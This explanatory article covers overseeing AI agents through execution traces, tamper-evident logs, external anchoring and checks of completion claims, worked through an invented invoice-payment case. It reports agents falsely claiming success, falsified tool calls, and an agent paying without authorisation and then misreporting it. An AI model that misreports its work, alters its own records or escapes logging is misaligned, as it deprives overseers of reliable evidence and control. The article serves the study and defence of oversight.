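# Overseeing AI agents through execution traces, verification and versioned revision

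## What trace-based oversight is

Trace-based oversight is a method of governing AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. An organisation using it records what the agent does during each task, checks the record against evidence and the agent's permissions, changes the agent's instructions or software where the check fails, and runs the task again. Most technical writing on the method dates from 2026. Much of it proposes designs or reports one company's experience, and there are few controlled comparisons.

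Trace-based oversight matters more as agents do more than answer questions. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting language models to outside software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools, which change something outside the model, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank balance. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download figures existed for only about a fifth of the packages that contain these tools. They count installations rather than uses, and they lean towards software developers, some of whom are only trying a tool out. The rise is therefore good evidence of what developers equip agents to do, but weaker evidence of what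 agents do in a company's daily business. Stein also found that the number of public packages able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Oversight has developed more slowly. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, wrote in July that no mature infrastructure yet existed for monitoring agents at the scale companies deploy them. They also consider the objection that a company could confine its agents with sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and limits on their abilities, and would then have less need to monitor them. They reply that confinement works against failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring is needed to catch the rest. That is fair, although a monitor also misses what nobody thought to look for. Most of the designs below combine confinement and monitoring.

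### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An **agent** is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as a database search, and software runs it and returns the result. The model then reads the result and proposes the next step, and this repeats until the model or the software ends the loop.

The software around the model is the **harness**. It supplies the model with context, carries out tool calls, enforces limits and records events. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls: what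 the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. This list covers nearly every point at which an organisation can intervene.

A **workflow** is the specified procedure that an agent follows: its steps, instructions, tools, permissions and checks. In a note on Anthropic's article *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. The article uses "workflow" only for systems in which prewritten code fixes the order of steps, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. The wider sense of "workflow" is more useful for oversight because a written procedure can fix every step or leave most of them to the model, and someone must be accountable for the procedure in both cases.

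A **run** is one execution of a workflow on one task. A **trace** is the ordered record of the events of one run, with their inputs, outputs and causal links. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, write a run as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₁, s₁, …, s_T)

in which s is the state of the whole system (the agent's memory and the databases it can reach, among other things), a is an action, o is the observation that the action produces, and T is the step at which the run ends. The notation makes it possible to state two sorts of requirement exactly. Some concern a single step, such as a ban on a certain tool. Others concern the order of steps, such as a rule that an approval must precede a payment, and a checker can only apply these to a record that preserves the order. In practice, Paduraru and his co-authors add, the recording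 software keeps only part of each state, such as identifiers and redacted parameters, so as to store less sensitive material.

A **verifier** is a program, model or person that judges whether a trace or a result meets a stated requirement. A **revision** is a proposed change to a workflow or harness. It becomes a new version once the organisation accepts it.

### An invented example: paying an invoice

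In this invented example, a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. Version 1 of the workflow has five steps: read the invoice, match it to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), get a manager's approval if the amount is above 5,000 euros, pay, and report completion. The agent starts processing invoice 208, for 7,200 euros, from a furniture supplier. The finance manager has already approved another invoice from the same supplier, number 193, for 6,400 euros.

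| Event | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens invoice 208 | Supplier's name and bank account; 7,200 euros |
| 2 | Searches for the purchase order | Order 61: same goods, 7,200 euros |
| 3 | Searches for an approval under the supplier's name | Finance manager's approval of invoice 193, 6,400 euros |
| 4 | Orders a payment of 7,200 euros for invoice 208 | Bank's confirmation |
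| 5 | Reports that it has paid invoice 208 with approval | Nothing |

Nobody authorised this payment, but a verifier that checks only the bank statement will pass the run, because the supplier received the right amount, in the right account, for goods the company ordered. At event 3, the agent searched by the supplier's name, found an approval for a different invoice, and treated it as the one it needed. On another day, the same search would lead the agent to pay an invoice that the manager was holding back because half the desks had arrived broken.

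Comparing the agent's report with the facts would catch only part of this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the case of invoice 208, the payment does exist. The fault is in how event 3 relates to event 4, and a checker finds it by comparing the invoice numbers in the approval and the payment. Paduraru and his co-authors likewise conclude, using the example of a customer-support assistant, that a test has to cover the sequence of tool actions and their side effects as well as the final answer. They propose a framework but report no empirical study of it.

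The comparison also depends on what the record contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the record omits a field that a rule requires, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied, no matter how many other events it holds. If the company's software had stored only "approval: yes" at event 3, an auditor could not have determined whether the run complied.

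### Run, record, verify, revise

The cycle has four steps. The agent runs the workflow on a task. The harness records events as they happen. A verifier compares the trace and the result with the stated requirements. If either fails to meet them, somebody proposes a revision, and once it is accepted, the next run uses the new version. For invoice 208, a short revision could tell the agent to search for approvals by invoice number and to refuse any payment above 5,000 euros whose supplier, invoice number or amount differs from those in the approval.

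OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* demonstrates the whole cycle with runnable code. An agent answers questions about a fictional company that an investor might buy, and the harness records traces of five runs. The company's documents contain deliberate contradictions. Annual recurring revenue is $43.0 million in the board's presentation but $36.9 million in the finance department's schedule, and repeating the board's figure as the official one is among the errors the exercise is designed to expose. Human and model reviewers comment on the traces, software turns their comments into repeatable tests, and another program ranks the most promising changes to the harness. A coding agent then implements them. OpenAI says a common starting point is for a developer to approve every change before it takes effect, with more automation later as trust in the tests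 grows. The data are synthetic and the exercise doesn't measure improvement, so it is evidence that the steps work together but not that they make agents safer.

Recording and checking form a cycle only when they lead to changes. The literature review *Loop Engineering* (2026) quotes a practitioner who objects that an agent run on a schedule is still largely a fixed procedure, and becomes a loop only when the outcome of one iteration feeds into the next.

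The same review finds that the design rule writers on the subject stress most is that whoever does the work should not also check it. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in a separate work also titled *Loop Engineering*, describe how an agent that checks its own work can go wrong. The agent asks a server to install a new version of a program, the server acknowledges the request, and the agent reports that the new version is running. But the acknowledgement proves only that the request arrived. At MewDesign, the design-software company whose practice they report, a verifier therefore checks the running system itself. Their account covers 26 work items at their own firm and includes no comparison group.

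### Three time scales

Changes happen at three speeds, and each needs its own controls.

A retry happens within one run and does not change the workflow. If the bank's system does not respond when the agent orders the payment, the agent may try again. This risks a second payment of 7,200 euros, because the agent cannot tell a lost reply from a lost order. Pang and colleagues have their agents check whether an effect already exists before producing it. Here, the agent would first search the bank's records for a payment against invoice 208. Retries also need a stopping rule. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) calls for one with named final states, including "blocked" and "exhausted", so that an agent that has used up its attempts does not report an error as a success.

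A change to the workflow, such as the corrected approval search, takes effect between runs and applies to every later invoice. A bad approval rule therefore spoils payments until somebody notices, not just one payment as a bad retry does. Agents can also carry over notes from earlier tasks, such as a note that a certain supplier always leaves out the order number. These notes alter later runs even though nobody has edited the workflow. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, wants every retained lesson to have a recorded origin, a limited scope and an expiry date.

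A release changes several components at once. The company might move to a newer model, replace its connection to the bank and raise the approval threshold to 6,000 euros. If wrong payments then appear, the trace of a single run may not show which change is responsible. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things that a release can include. Song proposes a release manifest, which lists the exact versions that the company deploys together, so that it can restore the earlier set as a whole. The agent's behaviour can also change when a provider retires a model, even if no one at the company has changed any code. Song recommends that the company test the replacement as it would any other release. Song, an independent researcher, illustrates the method on constructed cases and has run no controlled experiment.

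### Older practices, and the difference from training

The cycle draws on four older practices. A financial audit trail lets an auditor follow a payment back through the ledger, the invoice and the order to the person who authorised it. Runtime verification monitors a program as it runs and compares its trace with a formal specification. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a record detectable, often with hash chains, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. In continuous integration, software teams rerun a set of tests on every proposed change before it enters the product.

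Continuous integration is the hardest practice to apply to agents. Its tests depend on the same input giving the same output, but a language model may respond differently on a second attempt, even, as Song points out, at the setting meant to remove randomness. How much this matters depends on where the company makes the revision. If it writes the new approval rule into the harness as code, the code makes the same comparison on every run. If it adds the rule to the model's instructions, the rule holds only when the model follows it, and one successful rerun of invoice 208 is weak evidence of how often the model will.

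Overseeing a workflow also differs from training a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a reviewer cannot tell from a changed weight which rule it affects. In trace-based oversight the weights usually stay fixed. The organisation changes the rest of the workflow, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines as every piece of code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. A reviewer can read these parts, compare an old approval step with a new one line by line, object to a word, and restore the old text if the new one fails.

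An agent's behaviour can change a good deal even when the model's weights stay the same. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is a difference of about one task versus six, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Training and workflow revision also use the record of a failure differently. Song describes reinforcement learning as adjusting weights by numerical scores over thousands of runs and discarding the reason each run failed. Someone who edits a workflow from its traces starts with that reason. Even a readable edit can have unforeseen effects, though. Song observes that the parts of a long prompt influence one another, so fixing one case routinely breaks another. The company would therefore have to rerun version 2 on invoices that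 version 1 handled properly, as well as on number 208.

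## The execution trace and what makes it trustworthy

People usually read a trace because something has gone wrong, often weeks after the run, and the reader may be an auditor who did not observe the agent. The trace must contain enough facts for that reader to reconstruct the run, and the reader needs some reason to believe them.

### What a trace must contain

For each event, someone unfamiliar with the run needs to know which event it was, when it happened, which earlier events led to it, who acted and on whose authority, which tool the agent called with which arguments, and what the tool returned. They also need the versions of the model, the tools and the prompt (the model's written instructions). The harness can record these versions once, at the start, if they don't change during the run.

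The table below shows the payment of invoice 208 in this form. Event 0 is new, and the other events keep their earlier numbers.

| Event | Time | Follows from | Actor and authority | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:14:02 | – | Scheduler, for the accounts department | Start workflow version 1 on invoice 208 | Versions of model, prompt and tools |
| 1 | 09:14:05 | 0 | Payment agent, right to read invoices | Open invoice 208 | Supplier, bank account, 7,200 euros |
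| 2 | 09:14:09 | 1 | Payment agent, right to read orders | Find order for these goods | Order 61, 7,200 euros |
| 3 | 09:14:12 | 1 | Payment agent, right to read approvals | Find approval by supplier's name | Approval 77: invoice 193, 6,400 euros, finance manager |
| 4 | 09:14:20 | 1, 2, 3 | Payment agent, approval 77 | Pay 7,200 euros for invoice 208 | Bank's confirmation |
| 5 | 09:14:23 | 4 | Payment agent | Report "paid with approval" | – |

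The fault is now visible in the record itself: event 4 relies on approval 77, which event 3 lists for invoice 193.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a recorder that divides each event into eight fields. Two of them separate the action the model proposed from the command the software ran, since these can differ. The other six hold the rules the software checked, any human approval, the effects, the documents and earlier results the agent used, the software versions, and the agent or person who delegated the task. For approvals, they want a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to one action, rather than a line of text. With the finance manager's approval tied to invoice 193 in this way, software that checked the signature would have refused to pay invoice 208.

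Separate fields also make a trace easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and his co-authors looked for the one event in which a certain safety rule was applied. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search by field returned only the right one. They wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared their recorder with a plain log, not a commercial monitoring product, so the size of the gap means little outside this test.

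It is easy to leave failed attempts and delegation out of a trace. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the trace holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or one rewritten to get around the policy. Similarly, if the payment agent had asked a second agent to look for the approval, a trace naming only the second agent would not show where the request came from.

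The model's version needs two entries, because a company may request a model by a general name and the provider then decides which dated version to run. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work at the software company JFrog, describe a format for recording the work of coding agents. It has separate fields for the requested and the actual model, but both are optional, so a log can meet the format's minimum requirements without naming the model.

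Designers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Kainan and Hershman include it. Bindschaedler and his co-authors leave it out because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Their trace would show that the agent paid based on approval 77, but not why the agent thought approval 77 was the right one.

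### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Most monitoring software stores a run as a set of spans. A **span** is the record of one operation, with its start, its end and a link to the operation that started it. *AI agent observability*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Sentry, gives the example of a web request that starts a research agent. The agent's span contains three model calls and three tool calls, and the last tool call hands the work to a writing agent, which has its own spans.

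This nesting records which operation started which, but not which results an operation relied on. In the invoice run, events 1 to 4 would appear side by side under the agent's span, and nothing would connect the payment to the approval search. Nian and colleagues also criticize current traces for making readers infer these dependencies. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) partly solves this by having every event that changes something point to the decision that allowed it.

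Programs can only exchange spans if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, is developing such names for generative AI. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a call to a model, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and running an agent. The second has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The text of the messages is optional. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows how one line of Python makes a program record its calls to OpenAI's models, but the record includes prompts and answers only if the developer turns on their capture. After an incident, a company that kept the default settings may therefore know when the agent called the model but not what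 the agent read.

OpenTelemetry gives its conventions the status "Development" and tells makers of existing software to keep using the older names by default until there is a stable version. Two products can therefore record the same model call differently. Sentry's example labels the call "gen_ai.request", which isn't among the operation names OpenTelemetry lists. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* announces that the project moved this work to a separate repository in 2026. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reported in August that the conventions there were still in development, and recommended paying attention to versions when adopting them. A company should store the version of the conventions with each trace, or an auditor may later misread the fields.

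Even a finished standard would leave much of the problem unsolved. Rhodes and Kang point out that OpenTelemetry is meant for debugging, not authorisation or replay.

### Four places to record a run

The same payment can leave a record in four places.

| Recorder | What it can record about invoice 208 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Whatever the model writes in its report | Anything the model omits or gets wrong |
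| The harness | Model calls, tool calls and results that pass through it | Actions by another route, and effects inside the bank |
| The tool gateway (software through which all calls to outside systems pass) | The request to the bank and the decision to allow it | The model's instructions, and calls that bypass the gateway |
| The affected system, here the bank | Every payment from the account, whoever ordered it | The approval the agent relied on |

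The agent's account is the weakest evidence, because the component under examination writes it. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, accepts such reports as useful, but not as evidence that the record is complete. Kainan and Hershman report that investigators of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

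A harness is better placed to keep the record, provided that the agent can't alter it. Kainan and Hershman describe three ways to capture a session. The harness can send each event to a recorder as it happens, the recorder can read the harness's transcript, or a proxy can record the traffic between the agent and its models and tools. Each method captures only the calls that reach it. They also want the log store and the signing key out of reach of every tool the agent can call, because if the agent can edit its own transcript, the harness's record becomes a self-report again. Their paper specifies these components but does not report running them.

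The gateway and the bank are independent of the agent's reasoning, and the bank may be independent of the company too. But the bank has no record of approval 77. An auditor therefore needs at least two of the four records. The bank's record shows which payments happened, and either the harness's or the gateway's shows how each came about.

### Integrity

A record has **integrity** if nobody has changed it since the recorder wrote it. Most designs protect integrity with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

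hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is event number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. So the fingerprint of event 5 depends on all the earlier events.

A toy version that can be checked by hand shows what happens when somebody edits the log. Each event of the invoice run is reduced to one number. The chain of fingerprints starts at 1. Each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the event's number and keeping the last three digits. Suppose a clerk later changes event 3 so that approval 77 appears to cover invoice 208 instead of invoice 193.

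| Event | Number in the log | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7200 | 207 | 207 |
| 2 | 61 | 510 | 510 |
| 3 | 193, changed to 208 | 763 | 778 |
| 4 | 7200 | 541 | 646 |
| 5 | 208 | 995 | 730 |

If the clerk edits only the event, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 778 where the log has 763, and knows that event 3 has changed. If the clerk also replaces the last three fingerprints, the new chain is consistent, and the auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new final fingerprint, 730, with a copy of the old one, 995, that the clerk could not reach.

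Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In the toy version this is easy, since an approval for invoice 1193 would also give 763. Real systems must also write the same event the same way every time, because reordering the fields changes the fingerprint. Bindschaedler and his co-authors chose a binary format with fixed rules because JSON, the text format most logs use, lets the same data be written in several ways.

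A **digital signature** stops the careful clerk. The recorder signs the final fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the clerk can't sign 730. Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they are protected, from level 0 (no protection) through append-only storage and hash chains to level 3 (signed). They say level 3 lets outsiders verify a record without relying on the original system. That claim is too strong when the company itself is under suspicion, because the company holds the key and can sign a rewritten log.

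The company can solve this through **external anchoring**, which means regularly depositing a fingerprint with somebody it doesn't control. To avoid depositing one for every event, it can combine many events in a **Merkle tree**. The software hashes each event, then repeatedly hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one, the Merkle root, remains. If the tree holds events 1 to 4, the company can prove to the furniture supplier that event 3 is in the tree by showing event 3, the fingerprint of event 4, and the joint fingerprint of events 1 and 2. The supplier recomputes the root and compares it with the deposited one, without seeing the other events. The proof grows slowly as the number of events increases, and needs about seven fingerprints for 100 events.

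*Agent Flight Recorder* combines all of this. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, groups events in batches of 100 and computes for each batch t

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the batch's Merkle root and Rₜ₋₁ the value for the previous batch, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Only Rₜ goes onto a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and his co-authors do not claim that everyone needs a blockchain. For an internal audit they consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough, and two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may find that simpler and cheaper. The blockchain is for parties who never agreed on whom to trust.

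They tested the prototype by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because, in their design, each event stores the fingerprint of the one before it, and no event follows the last. Adding Merkle roots raised detection to 100%. In a fork, a company keeps two versions of a log and shows a different one to each party. Neither method detected forks, because each version is internally consistent, but comparison with the anchored values exposed all of them. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program implements it correctly.

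Anchoring also leaves recent events exposed, since an intruder can rewrite whatever the company has not yet anchored. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events exposed. A projection from measured computation and assumed prices puts the cost of anchoring 100,000 events in such batches at about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

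None of these methods slows an agent noticeably. The Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds per event. That figure comes mostly from synthetic workloads, although a replay of five real coding traces with 38 events in total showed a similar pattern. Rhodes and Kang's prototype adds about 2.7 milliseconds per execution on a single machine. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for Aegis, a separately published system that checks each call against policy and signs the record. The developers made these measurements themselves and each measured something different, but all three delays are tiny compared with a typical model response, which Nian and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds. Even so, they found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected their records cryptographically.

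### Completeness

A record is **complete** if it contains every relevant event. Hashes and signatures can't establish this, because they apply only to events that reached the recorder. Suppose the payment agent finds a second connection to the bank, left over from an old test, and pays invoice 208 through it. The harness never records event 4. It chains and signs the remaining events correctly, and every integrity check passes. Bindschaedler and his co-authors state that completeness is not one of their goals, and that nobody can detect from their log alone that an event is missing within a batch.

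To find a missing event, an auditor needs to know from elsewhere what the log should contain. Brömme proposes a simple measure,

C = M / N

where N is the number of events that must appear according to an independent source, and M is the number of those events for which the log holds a validated record. If the bank's statement lists 40 payments on a given day and the company's traces account for 38 of them, C is 0.95 and the auditor has two payments to look into. If the company takes N from its own traces, it gets 38 out of 38, and the missing payments vanish from the calculation. Even C = 1 shows only that the expected events are present. A payment from an account the auditor has never heard of would not affect it. Brömme's paper is a working draft that proposes concepts, and nobody has yet tested the measure on a running system.

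Rhodes and Kang try to make omissions impossible instead of finding them afterwards. In their design, only one component, the effector, holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything, and it must get a sealed receipt from the recorder before acting. If only the effector can log in to the bank, every payment has a record. The argument fails if somebody leaves a working password elsewhere, as with the forgotten test connection.

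They build this condition into a formal guarantee. Each run has a contract, which states what the agent may do, on whose behalf and until when. A validator accepts the trace only if five conditions hold: an approved and unexpired contract stands at the start; every action with an effect has its own permission from the gateway; nothing changes after a refusal; the hash chain and signatures are intact; and the declared inputs match the recorded ones. Rhodes and Kang then show that, if the gateway and the recorder are themselves uncompromised, the probability that an attacker gets a false trace past the validator is at most

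negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers attacks that break a signature or hash function, and is negligible when the key length λ is large enough. The others are the probabilities that an effect escapes the record, that the run depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs out of order. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate these three for any real company, and say that operational controls, not cryptography, determine them. The formula is useful mainly because it shows where the remaining risk lies. A company with excellent cryptography but careless password management has a large ε_tc, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

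Rhodes and Kang's worked example is an agent that looks up how a company's share price has moved over two weeks. The planning software requests four broad groups of abilities, the policy resolves them into 13 specific ones, and the agent uses two. Four events anchor the trace: the creation of the task, the sealing of the contract, the fetching of the prices and the final answer. If the agent also tries to order shares and the gateway refuses, the validator rejects any trace that then contains a change to the trading account. It cannot catch a change that the agent makes without leaving a record. In tests with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack, the validator rejected every trace that Rhodes and Kang had altered or stripped of the gateway's permission. They say this confirms the mechanism but not the security of a deployed system. Both work for AlphaBitCore, the company that developed the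 prototype.

Little can be recovered once events are missing from a trace. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an investigator without logs can work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, far too low to assign blame. The method also cannot establish whether an agent obeyed a rule.

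### Truth of content

A record can be intact and complete and still contain a false statement. In event 5 of the invoice run, for example, the agent falsely reported that it had paid with approval. The harness recorded the report exactly, and the hash chain will preserve it for as long as the company keeps the log.

Brömme's model is designed to prevent people from reading too much into such records. For every claim, it requires a statement of the event, the property claimed, the mechanism supporting that property, the assumptions, the limits and the threat addressed. For approval 77, a signed and anchored record supports the claim that somebody using the finance manager's key approved invoice 193 no later than the anchoring date. This assumes that the manager kept the key safe. The record does not establish that the manager had the authority to approve the invoice, understood it or decided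 wisely.

False content can also come from outside. In the share-price example, an attacker who replaces the recorded prices afterwards breaks the fingerprints, and the validator rejects the trace. But if the website supplied wrong prices, the recorder would store them and the trace would pass. An intruder who takes over the recorder's computer could also produce a false trace that passes. Bindschaedler and his co-authors adopt a limit that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described for audit logs in 1999, that cryptography can protect entries written before a break-in but cannot ensure that later ones are true.

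Weak security therefore undermines a trace even when the logging is sound. Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The scan counted possible weaknesses in program code, so it does not measure how often traces are false.

### Replayability

A record is **replayable** if someone can use it to work through the run again and reach the same result. The word covers two procedures that prove different things.

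In the first, software feeds the recorded outputs back in order, without contacting the model or the bank. It takes the recorded reply to the approval search, then the model's recorded decision to pay, and checks that the harness's code reaches the same state as before. Rhodes and Kang prove that such a replay gives the same result if the software always responds identically to identical inputs and the record contains every input the run depended on. In the share-price example, the record must include the web page the agent took the prices from, because the page will have changed by the time of the replay.

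The second procedure gives the model the same instructions and lets it answer again. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it may search by invoice number this time. Developers can fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. A different answer therefore doesn't show that the trace is false, and an identical one doesn't show why the model paid the first time.

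The difference affects how a company can test a revision. If version 2 has the new approval rule in code, replaying the old trace is a fair test because the rule receives the same inputs and blocks event 4. If version 2 instead has an instruction for the model to search by invoice number, the replay fails at that search because the recording only has the reply to a search by supplier's name. The company then needs a working copy of the approvals system and several fresh runs.

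### Storage, retention and personal data

The events themselves take up little space. Rhodes and Kang measured about 1.1 kilobytes for a compressed trace of eight events, which comes to about 330 megabytes for 10,000 runs a day kept for 30 days. A replay also needs the documents, web pages and tool results, which Rhodes and Kang expect to add ten to a hundred times as much for agents that read long texts. A company that wants to replay such runs would therefore need several gigabytes for a month of runs, and perhaps more than 30.

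Those inputs also contain most of the personal data. An invoice may contain a sole trader's name, home address and bank account, and the company may have to delete them on request. In a simple hash chain, deletion looks like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by chaining only a short record of each event, with a fingerprint of the full content, and storing the encrypted content separately. The company can then delete the content and leave the chain intact. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

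The keys of a batch all derive from one batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. Destroying the key of a single event does not erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can compute the event's key again. The company must therefore destroy or replace the batch key as well. Bindschaedler and his co-authors do not claim that erasure by this method satisfies the EU's data-protection law. Whether it does depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps its data, and whether the remaining details, such as times and tool names, still identify a person.

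Companies also face pressure to keep records longer. Kainan and Hershman note that the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, starting no earlier than December 2027. Deleting records can also remove evidence needed in a later dispute. If the company erases the content of event 3 after 30 days and the supplier disputes the payment after 60, the remaining fingerprint proves that a record of the approval search existed, but nobody can find out which invoice the approval was for.

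## Checking claims against evidence

A verifier has to check the agent's claim that it paid invoice 208 "with approval" against evidence from another source.

### Why "done" is only a claim

Agents often report success that they have not achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The reports came from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

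The agents had often done real work. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it concerned the old version, which was still running.

How often agents falsely claim success depends on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of a customer-service benchmark. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs where only the agent could act on the customer's account, but in 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could act too. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, three agents, one running on GPT-6 Astra, claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts.

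Admissions of failure look more reliable than claims of completion, though the evidence is thin. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares the final reports of agents that build other agents with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

### Definitions of done and completion receipts

A **definition of done** lists the conditions that must hold before a task counts as complete. A **completion receipt** is evidence attached to the claim of completion, which a verifier can check without trusting the agent. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, treats a task as complete only when an independent verifier accepts the receipt's evidence that the task meets the definition of done. A rejected receipt stays in the record and a successful retry adds a new one, so a later reader can see that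 the first attempt failed verification.

A verifier should define success before it looks at the evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that derives the conditions for success from the task alone, before it sees the agent's answer, files or trace. This prevents the agent from shrinking the goal to something it has already achieved, such as passing the tests it was given. The system also specifies the weakest evidence that can settle each condition. The recorded tool calls are enough for some conditions, while others require the verifier to inspect what the agent delivered.

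*StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in a table with the host cities of three annual conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, which makes 21 cells. The agent claimed to be finished after filling 8. The harness treated this as a proposal, checked the cells, rejected the claim, and accepted completion only when all 21 were full. This is a single illustrative case, but the check is easy to run and needs no judgment.

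For invoice 208, a definition of done could have three conditions.

| Condition | Evidence | Where the verifier looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 euros went to the supplier for invoice 208 | Entry on the account statement | Bank | Met |
| The company paid only once | No second entry for invoice 208 | Bank | Met |
| An authorised manager approved this invoice before payment | Approval naming the invoice, supplier and amount | Approvals system, searched by invoice number | Not met |

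A receipt containing only the bank's confirmation would leave the third condition open, and the verifier would refuse to close the task.

### Independence of source

Evidence has an **independent source** if the verifier reads it from a system other than the one that started the action. Pang and colleagues call this source-independent verification, which does not necessarily require a second person, organisation or model. In their deployment example, the server's "accepted" response is not independent evidence because it comes from the system that took the request. To establish that the new software is running, the verifier has to read the version from the running program, check that the program is healthy and try it as a user would. Each of these observations supports a different claim, and a passed test or a successful build cannot replace any of them.

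Five proposed software changes at their own company reached the point of release to a test environment. Three went ahead with evidence from the running system, and two stopped before release. These five cases show that a team can work this way, but not how many errors the practice avoids.

The bank's confirmation in event 4 has the same weakness as the server's reply because it is only a response to the payment order. At some banks it may mean only that the bank has queued the order and could still reject it. The account statement, which the verifier fetches with its own query, shows whether the money left. Neither document contains anything about approval, so even a source fully independent of the agent can be irrelevant to the condition being checked.

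Checking each action does not replace checking the whole task, because every action can succeed and still leave a cup on the wrong shelf. In the robot experiments of *RUIBench* (2026), agents claimed to have completed the task in 87.5% of failed attempts. When the software reported to them which individual actions had failed, the share fell only to 81.2%.

### Correct and governed results

A company that checks only outcomes will find nothing wrong with the payment of invoice 208. Salas calls a result **correct** if the workflow reaches the expected outcome, and **governed** if inspectable records also support the decision, its completion and the response to later changes, such as an amended policy. Salas's prototype, MATRIX, surrounds a language model with fixed rules. The model reads documents and proposes decisions, while MATRIX records which policies and facts each decision relied on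 and checks the completion receipts.

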